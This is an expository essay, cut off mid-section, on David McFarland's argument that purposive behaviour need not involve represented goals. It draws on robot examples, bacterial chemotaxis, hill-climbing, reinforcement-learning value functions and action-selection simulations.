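# Hill-climbing and goal-pursuit: David McFarland's critique of goal representation, and whether optimising systems have goals

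## Three ways for behaviour to have a goal

David McFarland, an ethologist (a biologist who studies behaviour), argued that scientists can explain the behaviour of animals, and even of people, without supposing that they internally represent the goals they seem to pursue. On his account, an animal that keeps adjusting to present costs and benefits can behave as if it had aims. The argument draws on zoology, robotics and the philosophy of mind, and it bears on any system that improves some quantity by small steps, which is called hill-climbing. Judging the argument first requires a clear account of what it means for behaviour to have a goal, because people use the phrase in several senses, and behaviour can have a goal in one sense but not another.

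McFarland's book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008) starts from a robot night watchman that has to identify intruders, call for help and budget its energy so that it can work again the next day. Suppose such a robot is guarding a warehouse, and when its battery runs low it breaks off its patrol, crosses the floor and docks at a charger. An observer would say that its goal is to recharge. An engineer could produce that behaviour in at least three ways.

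She could make the robot wander at random once its battery voltage falls below some level. It turns whenever it meets a wall, and stops when two contacts on its front touch the charger's terminals and close a circuit that cuts the motors. This robot responds to reaching the charger, but nothing steers it there.

She could instead put a lamp on the charger and two light sensors on the robot, and connect each sensor to the motor on the opposite side. Stronger light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the robot turns left, and it reaches the lamp from almost anywhere in the room. It can't detect that it has arrived, so unless she adds a switch, it will keep driving against the charger's casing.

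Or she could store the charger's coordinates in the robot's memory and write a routine that compares them with the robot's current position and selects movements that reduce the difference.

On an ordinary night an onlooker might not be able to tell the lamp-follower from the robot with the stored coordinates. But if someone moves the charger and its lamp while a robot is on its way, the lamp-follower curves towards the new spot, while the robot with the coordinates drives to the old location and finds only empty floor. The wanderer carries on as before and docks whenever it bumps into the terminals. The machine that stores a goal does worst here, so success in a changed setting does not by itself show that a system stores one.

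McFarland named each design. A *goal-achieving* system recognises a certain state once it is reached and then changes its behaviour, as the wandering robot does by stopping. The recognition need not be mental. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's blog post about the book, notes that it can be implicit and gives the example of a doorbell buzzer, which sounds when pressing the button completes the circuit.

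The lamp-follower is a *goal-seeking* system. Its design makes it tend towards a certain state "without the goal being represented within the system", in McFarland's words, as quoted in *Guilty Robots*, a short blog post on the book. The post's example is a marble circling in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom because of the bowl's shape and friction. The example may be the blogger's own, and it fits the definition loosely, since nobody need have designed the bowl to bring marbles to its centre.

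A *goal-directed* system has a representation of the state to be reached, and that representation guides what it does. The robot with the stored coordinates is goal-directed. A thermostat and a person making a plan are too, according to the same blog post, so the category depends on the kind of mechanism and has little to do with how clever the system is. A real machine may also combine these features, e.g. by following a lamp and then stopping when its contacts close.

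The older literature used "goal-directed" much more widely than McFarland did, which causes confusion. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates two debates that share the word. In the mid-twentieth century, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel applied it to almost any living process with a reliable endpoint, including the growth of a tadpole into a frog and a bacterium's movement towards oxygen. Nagel identified such processes by a system's ability to reach the endpoint by different routes and to compensate for disturbances on the way. He added a condition meant to exclude the marble in the bowl, on the ground that simple physical law accounts for its movement. Ethologists came to use the word more narrowly, for behaviour that stems from a mental representation of a goal. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed in Mayr and Nagel's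 sense, but ethologists use it as a standard example of an instinct that is not goal-directed. McFarland's usage is close to the ethologists', but his definition covers representations in general, so it can include machines.

### What makes a representation explicit

The narrow usage depends on what counts as a representation. In the 2008 book, McFarland required an explicit representation to have "a physically identifiable bearer of the information", which he calls the token, and something that uses the information, "most likely someone". Information that is simply part of a procedure does not qualify.

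The charging robots show what the definition requires. In the robot with stored coordinates, an engineer can find the memory location that holds them and overwrite it, and the robot will drive somewhere else. The navigation routine that reads this location could count as the user, though McFarland's phrase "most likely someone" makes it unclear whether a routine is enough. The lamp-follower has no such part. Its wiring embodies the rule "turn towards the brighter side", and its currents carry information about where the lamp is at the moment, but no component stands for being at the charger or having a full battery.

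Lanz and McFarland (1995), in *On representation, goals and cognition*, had already argued that representation presupposes design and requires a user, whereas information exists whether or not any system uses it. The voltage of the robot's battery carries information about the remaining charge even if no circuit reads it. On their view, the voltage represents nothing until some system gains access to it and uses it.

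These conditions are arguably too demanding. McFarland also reserved the word "cognitive" for processes that manipulate explicit representations, which leaves it unclear whether an animal that finds its way home without an inner map is doing anything cognitive. He framed this definition with a contrast between realists and functionalists about belief. A realist, in McFarland's sense, credits a system with a belief only if one could in principle identify that belief apart from its role in the system. A functionalist also accepts beliefs that are merely implicit in how the system works. A realist would therefore say that the lamp-follower has no belief about the charger, while a functionalist might say that it has one.

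The definition is not meant to rule out representations. Okasha takes McFarland's 1989 papers to imply that he did not believe in mental representation at all. Whether or not that is right about 1989, it is hard to reconcile with the later book, where McFarland writes that computer scientists have no problem giving a robot explicit representations, but that other aspects of mentality trouble them. In 2008 he doubted whether animals have such representations, and he usually concluded that the evidence was not yet enough to decide.

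### Goals and functions

"Its goal is to recharge" can also mean that recharging is the function of docking. The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and the function of a device is the effect for which somebody designed it. Neither effect has to be represented anywhere inside the system. Many things have functions but are not the kind of thing that could have a goal. Okasha points out that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Function and goal are easier to confuse in the case of behaviour, because saying that the function of a bird's dance is to attract mates sounds the same as saying that this is the dance's goal.

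The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal and function of the same behaviour can differ. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lights can establish this. He said its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since the oxygen varies with the sunlight.

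Okasha points out that although the plankton respond mainly to light, they probably benefit from a correlate of light intensity other than oxygen, such as escape from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because he needed only a case in which animals track one thing and benefit from another that usually goes with it. But the case does not show that plankton are goal-directed in McFarland's sense. Wright inferred the goal from how the animals respond to lamps, and a mechanism as simple as the lamp-follower's could produce that response.

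Wright also suggested that a function may be a later consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha is less persuaded by this, because if a goal state leads to a further effect that helps the animal survive or reproduce, then reaching the goal state helps the animal too. Calling only the last effect "the" function is therefore partly a matter of convention. The same difficulty arises with the night watchman robot. Docking charges the battery, a charged battery keeps the robot on patrol, and customers will buy a robot that stays on patrol. An engineer could call any of these effects the function of docking without making a factual mistake.

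In *The point of view of a zoologist*, an abstract for a talk on robots, McFarland described what he called the principle of optimal design. It holds that any system that changes over successive versions will tend towards the best configuration for the pressures acting on those versions, whether from natural selection or from a market. He concluded that the main design features of a real robot, as opposed to a laboratory toy, must relate to the resources it needs to stay viable. A robot that cannot find its charger will not last, so we should expect successful robots to be good at finding chargers. The principle gives no reason to expect one of the three mechanisms rather than another, unless one needs fewer resources or is more reliable.

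### Agent, designer and observer

Lanz and McFarland also concluded from the variety of purposive behaviour that different kinds involve different notions of a goal, and that the goals themselves look different to the agent, the designer and the naive observer. With the lamp-follower, the observer sees a machine trying to recharge, and the designer wanted the warehouse guarded all night. The robot itself contains nothing that represents either state. If a cleaner leaves a brighter lamp on in the far corner, the robot will go there, and the observer will have to revise the description of its goal.

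McFarland's book has a longer thought experiment about a robot sheepdog. The robot can round up a flock on its own, and its user can only urge it to go faster or slower. Its overriding rule is to keep the flock together. One day a sheep is lame, and the robot slows down to match it. The user would rather leave the animal behind, so he orders the robot to speed up, although he knows the rule forbids it. The robot goes slightly faster and then slows again. He repeats the order and nothing happens. Then the robot suddenly accelerates, leaves the lame sheep behind and gathers the rest.

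To the user, the robot seems to have realised what he wanted. He asks the designer, who says he forgot to mention that this was a type-II robot, the same as type-I "but a bit more intelligent". That answer does not settle whether the robot represented the user's wish, but the designer can at least answer further questions. McFarland compares the robot with his dog Border, who comes to him with a special yip and a fixed stare when she wants water, food or to go out. One could easily describe her in the same terms as the robot, but McFarland remarks that "we cannot ask the designer" about her, and we cannot rely on language either, as we can with a child.

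An ethologist is therefore usually in the position of the observer. Okasha argues that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined, because many different endpoints are compatible with the same movements. Asking what the system would do in other circumstances may help, as moving the charger does, but he thinks it better to give up on purely behavioural definitions and appeal directly to what is going on inside the system.

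### The Oxford seminars

McFarland became Reader in Animal Behaviour in Oxford's zoology department in 1974 and retired from the university in 2000, according to Oxford University Press. He then spent two years as Professor of Biological Robotics at the University of the West of England, which partly explains why his argument about animals refers to robots so often. He was interested in the question long before the 2008 book, and had discussed intentions in a short commentary, *Intentions as goads* (McFarland, 1983).

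The dispute took shape in a series of graduate seminars at Balliol College, Oxford, during the 1980s. Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls that the seminars grew out of his collaboration, as a physiologist, with the philosopher Alan Montefiore, and that McFarland and the philosopher Kathy Wilkes also organised them. Noble and Montefiore were mostly on one side, with Wilkes and McFarland on the other. Each side had a scientist and a philosopher, which Noble takes as a sign that scientists are not neutral about the concepts used to explain behaviour.

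The seminars led to a book, *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), in which McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues set out their positions and then debated them. The neuroscientist Shawn Lockery and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had not attended the seminars, also contributed. The views ranged from McFarland's doubt that the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal at all to Montefiore's insistence that nobody can make sense of meaningful language without it.

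Two rival explanations of behaviour that looks purposive recur throughout the debate. In the first, the animal has an inner representation of the state to be reached and selects actions because they are likely to bring that state about. In the second, the animal makes whatever adjustment best suits the current costs and benefits, and natural selection has shaped these adjustments so that they tend to end in a useful state that nothing inside the animal represents.

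## How hill-climbing works and how far it can see

The robot that follows a lamp to its charger is a simple hill-climber. It samples the light at two neighbouring points, turns towards the brighter one, and samples again as it rolls forward. On a map of the warehouse that shows brightness as height, the robot climbs until it reaches the lamp.

The computer scientist Andrew Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, describes the general procedure. It needs a set of possible configurations, a measure of how good each one is, and a rule for which configurations are neighbours, i.e. which ones a single small change can reach. For the robot, these are the positions on the floor, the brightness at each position, and the positions a few centimetres away. The climber then follows a short routine:

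1. Start from some configuration.
2. Look among its neighbours for a better one.
3. If there is one, move to it and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

Some versions take the first improvement they find, and others examine all the neighbours and take the best. Neither keeps a record of earlier steps or searches the whole landscape, so hill-climbing needs very little memory or computation.

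### Local maxima, plateaus and step size

Suppose someone leaves a dim lamp on near the robot, while the charger's bright lamp shines from across the room. Close to the dim lamp, every direction leads somewhere darker, so the robot stays there. It has reached a *local maximum*, a configuration at least as good as all its neighbours. A *global maximum* is at least as good as every possible configuration. The robot cannot tell which kind it has reached, because that depends on places it has not sampled. Barto calls the procedure greedy because it takes the best nearby option even if this rules out a better one later, and irrevocable because it never returns to an earlier configuration that looked more promising.

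Barto thinks plateaus are probably a more serious problem than local maxima. The part of the warehouse that the lamp does not reach is a plateau: both sensors give the same reading there, so the robot has no slope to follow. Barto's own example is a search through all possible lists of cooking instructions, judged by taste. Almost every random list produces something inedible, and so do similar lists. Hill-climbing can therefore improve a recipe that already works, but it is unlikely to find one in the first place.

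The size of the steps also matters. Suppose a hill's height at position x is −x², so the summit is at 0, and a climber starts at x = 1, where the slope is −2. The climber moves by the slope multiplied by a number called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.8 and gets closer to the summit with each step. With 1, it jumps to −1, which is as high as where it started, and then jumps back and forth for ever. With 1.2, it lands at −1.4, lower than where it started. A tiny step size avoids overshooting, but progress may be too slow.

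Engineers can partly get around these problems by letting the climber take an occasional step downhill, which may free it from a local maximum. They can also replace the measure of goodness with a more informative one that the system learns from experience.

### How a bacterium climbs

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, is a natural example of a hill-climber. It swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, called attractants, in a process known as chemotaxis. According to the biophysicist Howard Berg's *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1988), the cell swims along a gently curving path, called a run, for about one second on average, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new and largely random direction. The review *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives the average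 change of direction as 68 degrees in thin liquid, so the new heading still leans somewhat towards the old one. Turner, Ping and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing Flagella while Tracking Bacteria*, found nearly the same run-and-tumble statistics in cells of different shapes and lengths, although cells from swarms rarely tumbled.

In uniform water the cell wanders at random. It tends to keep going for longer than usual when the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, but a fall in concentration leaves the run at its ordinary length. Over many runs the cell therefore drifts uphill.

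The cell detects the slope by comparing concentrations over time. Comparing its front with its back would not work, because a swimming cell always absorbs slightly more molecules at the front, so every direction would register as an improvement. Macnab and Koshland (1972) tested this by rapidly mixing bacteria from one uniform concentration into another. The concentration was the same everywhere by the time they started observing, so cells that compared front with back should have swum normally. Instead, they behaved as if they were in a gradient. In another experiment that Berg recounts, an enzyme generated an attractant evenly throughout the liquid. Runs in every direction became longer, although there was no spatial gradient.

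In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, Segall, Block and Berg (1986) measured how far back in time bacteria compare chemical concentrations. They tethered cells to glass, changed the concentration around them and recorded how the cells' motors responded. The cells gave a positive weight to the concentration over the past second and a negative weight to that over the three seconds before, and responded to the difference. Earlier concentrations had no effect. Mutants without the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups on the receptors did not make this comparison.

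This suggests that the state of the receptors records recent concentrations. One could perhaps call that state a token in McFarland's sense, if some other part of the cell counts as its user. But it would be a token of the concentration a few seconds ago. Nothing known in the cell represents the peak, so in McFarland's terms the bacterium is goal-seeking.

Averaging over about a second suits the cell's circumstances. Berg explains that molecules reach the receptors at random, so an average over much less than a second would be too noisy. An average over much more than a second would span several tumbles and reflect a direction in which the cell was no longer swimming. Longer runs would not solve this, because collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds. When Berg's group simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, the cells drifted up the gradient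 at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed.

The bacterium follows the four-step routine except that, as Barto points out, it can examine a neighbouring position only by moving there. Many of its runs lead downhill, but the overall trend is upwards.

It is also hard to say which quantity the cell's response is best at improving. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State*, a theoretical paper, compared climbing quickly with staying near a peak afterwards. The two conflict because a bacterium with the best response for gathering near peaks would at first drift down the gradient. A compromise between the two closely matches the response that Segall and his co-authors measured.

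### Climbing on long-run value

Whether hill-climbing is myopic, weighing only the immediate consequences of a choice, depends on the quantity being climbed. *E. coli* responds to the last four seconds and does not anticipate what comes next. But if the quantity includes later rewards, a climber can give up something now to get more later.

Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that deals with learning from reward, has a standard way of constructing such a quantity. A *value function* stores an estimate, for each situation, of the total future reward to be expected from it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain value functions in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In a world where each action always has the same result, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

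V(s) = max over actions of [r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the present situation and V(s) is its value. For each available action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and V(s′) is the value of that situation. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. "Max over actions" means calculating the sum in brackets for each action and taking the largest. If an action can have several results, the full equation averages over them, weighted by probability.

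Suppose an animal stands at a fork and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it goes left, it finds seeds worth 2 and the episode ends. If it goes right, it gets nothing immediately, then reaches a fruit worth 10 at the next step, and the episode ends. The value of going left is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, and the value of going right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of the fork is the larger of these, 9.

An animal that climbs on immediate reward compares 2 with 0 and goes left, while one that climbs on value compares 2 with 9 and goes right. At the moment of choice, both take the option with the larger number. The second animal would still pass up the seeds if the fruit were 15 steps away, since the fruit's value would then be about 2.06. At 16 steps the value would be about 1.85, and the animal would take the seeds.

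The second animal doesn't need any representation of the fruit. At the fork, it needs only two stored numbers, 2 for going left and 9 for going right. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), the neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan call this caching, because the animal stores a single number for how good each action is and keeps no record of what the action produces.

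The animal can learn these numbers without looking more than one step ahead. Suppose all values start at 0, and after each step the animal moves the stored value halfway towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the value of the place it has reached. On its first trip to the right, the fruit's location still has a value of 0, so the value of going right stays at 0. But eating the fruit raises the value of that location to 5. On the second trip, the value of going right rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, which is more than the seeds are worth. After more trips it approaches 9.

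The learning can still get stuck, like the robot beside the dim lamp. If the animal always chooses the higher number and happens to try the left path first, it will go left every time and never find the fruit. To escape, it needs to try the other path occasionally.

Value can also help with plateaus. Sutton and Barto describe a grid of 25 squares in which most moves bring no reward. Leaving one square brings a reward of 10, leaving another brings 5, and trying to step off the edge brings −1. A climber guided by immediate reward would have no slope to follow over most of this grid. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values rise steadily from 11.7 in the furthest corner to 24.4 at the square with the reward of 10, which is the only peak. Sutton and Barto show that choosing greedily is optimal in the long run if the values are exactly right.

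The stored values are rarely fully accurate. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and the same chapter estimates that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Practical systems therefore have to approximate the values, and an error can create a local maximum that the true values do not have. A system that climbs learned values can be far-sighted only to the extent that those values are accurate.

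### When the outcome loses its value

Now suppose the fruit becomes worthless to the animal, e.g. because it eats the same kind of fruit somewhere else and falls ill. The stored value of going right is still 9. The illness changes nothing at the fork, because the number 9 has no link to the fruit. The animal goes right again, and its values start to fall only as it reaches the fruit and gets nothing from it. If it corrects its values by half each time, as before, this is what happens:

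| Trip | Value of going right | Value of the fruit's location | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | right |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | right |
| 3 | 6.75 | 2.5 | right |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.25 | right |
| 5 | 2.81 | 0.63 | right |
| 6 | 1.69 | 0.31 | left |

The values are from before each trip. The first disappointment does not affect the choice at the fork, because it lowers only the value of the fruit's location. The animal makes five useless trips before it changes direction.

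A different animal might store what each path leads to and, separately, how good each food is. Before the illness, it calculates 0.9 × 10 = 9 and goes right, so an observer cannot distinguish it from the first animal. After the illness, it calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 and goes left on the next trip. The standard names for these methods, used by Dayan and Berridge (2014) in *Model-Based and Model-Free Pavlovian Reward Learning*, are *model-free* for choice from cached values and *model-based* for choice that uses a representation of how the world works.

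Daw and his co-authors point out that model-based choice, which can involve working through a long sequence of possible consequences, takes time and memory, and that errors can build up along the way. Reading a cached value is quick, so an animal may do better with one when its world is stable, even though the value adjusts slowly when something changes.

Experimenters can test for this difference by making a reward unattractive outside the task, then checking whether the animal immediately stops working for it. They withhold the reward during the test because an animal with cached values could otherwise gradually relearn them.

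The test isn't perfect, because an animal can fail it while still representing the outcome. Daw and his co-authors review evidence that moderately trained rats press a lever less once the food has lost its value, while rats with much more training on a simple task carry on. But rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain, remain sensitive to the change even after long training. Intact rats probably also keep some knowledge of the outcome, but a habit controls their lever pressing. Failing the test therefore shows only which process controlled the animal's behaviour on that occasion.

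An animal might also pass without representing the outcome. Drummond and Niv (2024) stress that habits can depend heavily on context, so someone can walk home out of habit and still turn left at the correct junction. Suppose the experimenter devalues the fruit by letting the animal eat as much of it as it wants. If the animal has often come to the fork with a full stomach, it may have cached one value for going right when hungry and a lower one for going right when full. It would then go left at once without representing anything about the fruit. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a change that the animal has not experienced in that setting.

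### Selection, learning and behaviour

In animals, at least three processes might be hill-climbing. Natural selection changes a population over generations, learning changes an individual over its lifetime, and behaviour changes what the individual does from moment to moment. These processes differ in what changes and in what improves. Barto makes a related point about artificial networks, where learning moves through possible settings of the network's connections, whereas a bacterium moves its body through water.

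The psychologist Thomas Hills (2006), in *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition*, describes a simulation that separates selection from behaviour. His simulated foragers had three genes, which set how sharply a forager turned while on food, how sharply it turned while off food, and how gradually it switched between the two after leaving food. The foragers searched a flat arena, and those that found more food had more offspring, with occasional mutations. When food lay in clumps, the population evolved to turn sharply on food and to straighten out gradually after leaving it. This keeps a forager near a clump until the clump seems to have run out.

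The genes fixed these rules for life, so no forager had to learn anything, and none compared its success with that of others. Selection improved the population's foraging over many generations, while each individual turned according to how recently it had met food. When Hills scattered the food so that finding one piece gave no clue to where the next was, the population did not settle on such a rule. Searching near the last piece no longer helped, so selection had in effect reached a plateau.

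A conclusion about one of these processes may not hold for another. Natural selection has no foresight, but its products may have it. Selection could favour an animal that stores the location of its nest and works out a direct route there, if this helps the animal survive. Hills cites the desert ant, which wanders widely in search of food but then heads almost straight home, apparently without using landmarks. The ant keeps track of its position from information it acquires along the way, so it does not need to follow a gradient back. If it ends up in slightly the wrong place, it searches around the spot where the nest should be. We would have to study the ant's mechanism to find out whether it represents its nest as a goal, because we can't infer this from the fact that natural selection works locally.

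The reverse inference fails too. A bacterium that reliably climbs a chemical gradient need not be improving its chances of survival. If an experimenter adds a substance that binds to the cell's receptors but that the cell can't use as food, the cell may still climb towards it. As with Wright's plankton, what the cell tracks can differ from what benefits it.

Learning can differ from behaviour in the same way. The animal at the fork learned its values through small corrections, each using information from only one step ahead, but it then passed up the seeds for a later reward. Observers might credit it with a plan if they saw only its choices, or expect it to take the seeds if they knew only its learning rule.

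## McFarland's argument from trade-offs

Natural selection acts on what an animal does, and a robot's customers pay for what it does, whatever mechanism lies behind the behaviour. McFarland nevertheless drew a conclusion about mechanisms from an argument about good design. One can set out his reasoning in four steps:

1. Natural selection, or competition between manufacturers, favours systems that balance all the costs and benefits of their behaviour.
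2. To do this, a system has to let the weight of each cost and benefit shift with its own state and its circumstances.
3. A system under the control of a represented goal holds to that goal whatever the other costs.
4. Well-designed systems are therefore not goal-directed.

The numbering and wording are a reconstruction, and McFarland's texts support some steps better than others. The claim about selection restates the principle of optimal design, which McFarland applied to markets as well as to nature. *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots* (McFarland and Bösser, 1993) is relevant to the claim about balancing. It analyses animals, people and autonomous robots as control systems with several tasks to manage, and has chapters on utility and on state and cost. McFarland's 2008 book also describes an "automaton" view of animals, in which behaviour adjusts automatically and the system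 is "attuned to produce the best compromise among the competing demands".

McFarland's conclusion depends most heavily on the claim that represented goals are rigid. The title of his 1995 chapter, *Opportunity versus goals in robots, animals and people*, fits that claim, but the blunt wording of step 3 is not his.

In his 1989 book with colleagues, McFarland also puts the conclusion in a weaker form, doubting that the study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal. Step 4 is a stronger claim, because an animal might contain represented goals even if scientists could manage without the concept. In their introduction to the book, Montefiore and Noble called his opening statement strikingly bold and reported that some of the group found his views rather extreme. They also thought that many working scientists probably took similar views for granted.

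The description of the well-designed system as a hill-climber is also part of the reconstruction. The first two steps of the argument are compatible with a system that balances its costs by making small local adjustments, by climbing learned values or by working out a plan.

### Costs that accelerate

An animal can't meet all its needs at once. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, imagines a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator is nearby. It could graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to avoid detection, but these actions make incompatible demands on its body. Tyrrell uses the term "behavioural final common path", from McFarland and the zoologist Richard Sibly, for the level at which an animal has to settle on a single action.

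In another of Tyrrell's examples, an animal has good food to its west (value 0.8) and middling food and water to its east (0.6 each). It should go west if only food matters, but if it is also thirsty, it may do better to go east, even though the food there is worse. Tyrrell calls an option that serves several needs at once a compromise candidate. An animal that pursued only the best food would miss the one to the east.

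McFarland, Sibly and the biologist Alasdair Houston developed the state-space approach to quantify such choices. It treats the animal's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each need. If the axes are hunger and thirst, an animal that lacks neither food nor water is at the origin. Eating moves the point towards zero on the hunger axis, drinking moves it towards zero on the thirst axis, and the point moves outwards again as time passes. The animal dies if the point crosses a boundary far from the origin.

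Each point also has a cost, which reflects the risk to the animal's survival and reproduction. The approach assumes that this cost accelerates, so each extra unit of deficit is worse than the one before. This is plausible because an animal with a small deficit can survive a dry day that could kill an animal close to the boundary.

The square of the deficit is a simple cost of this kind. Reducing a deficit from x to x − 1 lowers the cost by x² − (x − 1)² = 2x − 1. If a mouthful of food reduces hunger by 1, it lowers the cost by 11 when hunger is 6 but by only 1 when hunger is 1, so each mouthful is worth less as the animal eats. No fixed ranking of food and water can therefore be right in every state, as step 2 requires.

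The argument relies on this curvature. If costs rose in a straight line, each mouthful and each sip would always reduce the cost by the same amount. An animal would then lose nothing by finishing eating before it drank, provided it had time for both and neither deficit came near the boundary.

It can also be hard to put a cost on the consequences of a behaviour. In *Tin men in pinnies*, a review of McFarland and Bösser's book, the roboticist St Johnston suspected that their utility theory could not easily handle emergent functionality, meaning useful abilities that arise when simple behaviours interact. For example, a robot might follow walls because one reflex turns it towards nearby surfaces and another turns it away from very close ones. Neither reflex has an obvious value by itself. This is a problem for a robot that has to calculate its own costs and benefits, but less of one for natural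 selection, which acts on the combined result.

### Six steps of eating and drinking

Suppose an animal has a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 4. On each of six steps it either eats, which cuts hunger by 1, or drinks, which cuts thirst by 1. After each step it incurs a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of its hunger and thirst. If it eats first, for instance, the penalty for that step is 5² + 4² = 41. The table compares four ways of allocating the six steps, first with no penalty for switching between food and water and then with a penalty of 5 per switch.

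| Rule | Hunger and thirst after each step | Cost without switching | Switches | Cost with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat until hunger is 0 | 5,4; 4,4; 3,4; 2,4; 1,4; 0,4 | 151 | 0 | 151 |
| Serve the larger deficit, and eat on ties | 5,4; 4,4; 3,4; 3,3; 2,3; 2,2 | 137 | 3 | 152 |
| Eat four times, then drink twice | 5,4; 4,4; 3,4; 2,4; 2,3; 2,2 | 139 | 1 | 144 |
| Take the cheaper next step, counting the switch | 5,4; 4,4; 3,4; 2,4; 1,4; 1,3 | 145 | 1 | 150 |

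If switching carries no penalty, the example supports McFarland. The animal that eats until its hunger is gone incurs a total penalty of 151, while the one that always reduces the larger deficit incurs 137, the lowest possible total. Both eat for the first three steps. The first animal then does worse because it spends the rest of its time on the last few units of hunger, which hardly matter, while its thirst stays at 4.

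But switching usually requires travel, because water and food are rarely in the same place. If each switch adds 5 to the total, the animal that serves the larger deficit switches three times and ends with 152, slightly more than the single-minded one. Eating four times and then drinking twice gives only 144. No sequence gives a lower total, although eating three times and drinking three times gives the same one.

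Commitment can result from a trade-off. When the animal's hunger is 3 and its thirst is 4, it goes on eating because that is the better option given the costs, though an observer might well say that it was determined to finish its meal.

The rule that serves the larger deficit does badly partly because it ignores the cost of switching. However, a local rule can do badly even if it includes that cost, as the last row shows. When hunger is 2 and thirst is 4, eating again brings a cost of 1² + 4² = 17 on the next step. Drinking brings 2² + 3² = 13, plus 5 for the switch, which makes 18, so the animal eats. But over two steps, the lowest total cost after eating first is 32, whereas drinking twice costs 26. This is because the whole switching cost falls on the first step, while the benefit is spread over both.

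A value function would solve this problem. If the animal had accurate stored values for each combination of hunger, thirst and current activity, it would switch in time while still choosing the option with the higher value at each step. The example therefore counts against myopic balancing, but not against every form of hill-climbing.

### Bryson's simulated animal

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson tested the value of weighing everything at once. She used a much richer setting, a simulated world that Tyrrell had built to compare theories of how animals choose actions. A small male animal has to find water and three kinds of nutrition, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs and wandering herds, groom itself, sleep in its den and find mates. It is blind at night and usually misperceives anything that isn't right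 next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

Tyrrell had tried several designs in this world and judged his own to be nearly optimal. All the parts of his system work in parallel. Each part continually computes its relevance to the animal's needs and surroundings, and the system combines all their recommendations before it chooses a single action. This lets it find compromise candidates and come close to the ideal of balancing every cost at every moment.

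Bryson designed Edmund to ignore much of this information. On each cycle it selects the most urgent need that its sensors have triggered, then follows one branch of a plan for meeting it. For example, fleeing from predators ranks above mating, which ranks above feeding. The animal regularly looks around for danger, but it waits at least five cycles before looking again so that less urgent activities get a turn. Bryson also removed the one part of the animal's program that had looked for a compromise between needs.

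The table gives the average number of matings in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants of it, first with the usual food supply and then with much less food.

| World | Edmund, usual food | Tyrrell's system, usual food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's system, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Noisier navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
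| Altered movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund clearly outperformed Tyrrell's system in three of the four worlds, and its advantage grew when food was scarce. Tyrrell's system did better in the fourth world, where activities such as running and mating used much less energy. With the usual food supply, this loss almost cancelled out Edmund's gains in the other three, and the overall difference between the systems was not statistically significant.

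The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Bryson improved Edmund by watching it fail in this world and correcting it. At one stage its animal scored only about 65% as well as Tyrrell's. She later ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six of its thresholds, retested the best settings and raised its performance by a quarter. However, she ran Tyrrell's system from his own code and reproduced his results.

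Bryson attributes Edmund's success to its simplicity. Edmund had 26 thresholds to set, while Tyrrell's system had 264 weights. In principle, a system that uses more information should do at least as well as one that ignores some of it, but only if somebody finds the right settings. The same difficulty applies to natural selection, which suggests a qualification to step 1. Selection can favour only designs that arise, and a rough priority list may evolve more easily than a mechanism that balances everything.

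These results don't show that represented goals are useful. Parts of Edmund's plans end when a sensor detects that the task is complete, which makes them goal-achieving in McFarland's sense, but this doesn't require a representation of the finished state that guides the animal towards it. Edmund also isn't stubborn, because it returns to its list of urgent needs on every cycle and can break off courtship to flee. The experiment shows that an agent may do well by ignoring many costs and benefits most of the time, but it leaves open whether represented goals make a system rigid.

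### Whether a represented goal has to be rigid

A simulation described by Liu et al. (2014) shows how harmful a rigid goal can be. The researchers made an agent "doggedly goal-directed" by raising the rewards it expected from one consumption goal and from the steps leading to it, and setting most of its other expected rewards to zero. The agent then missed opportunities, and its net utility fell sharply.

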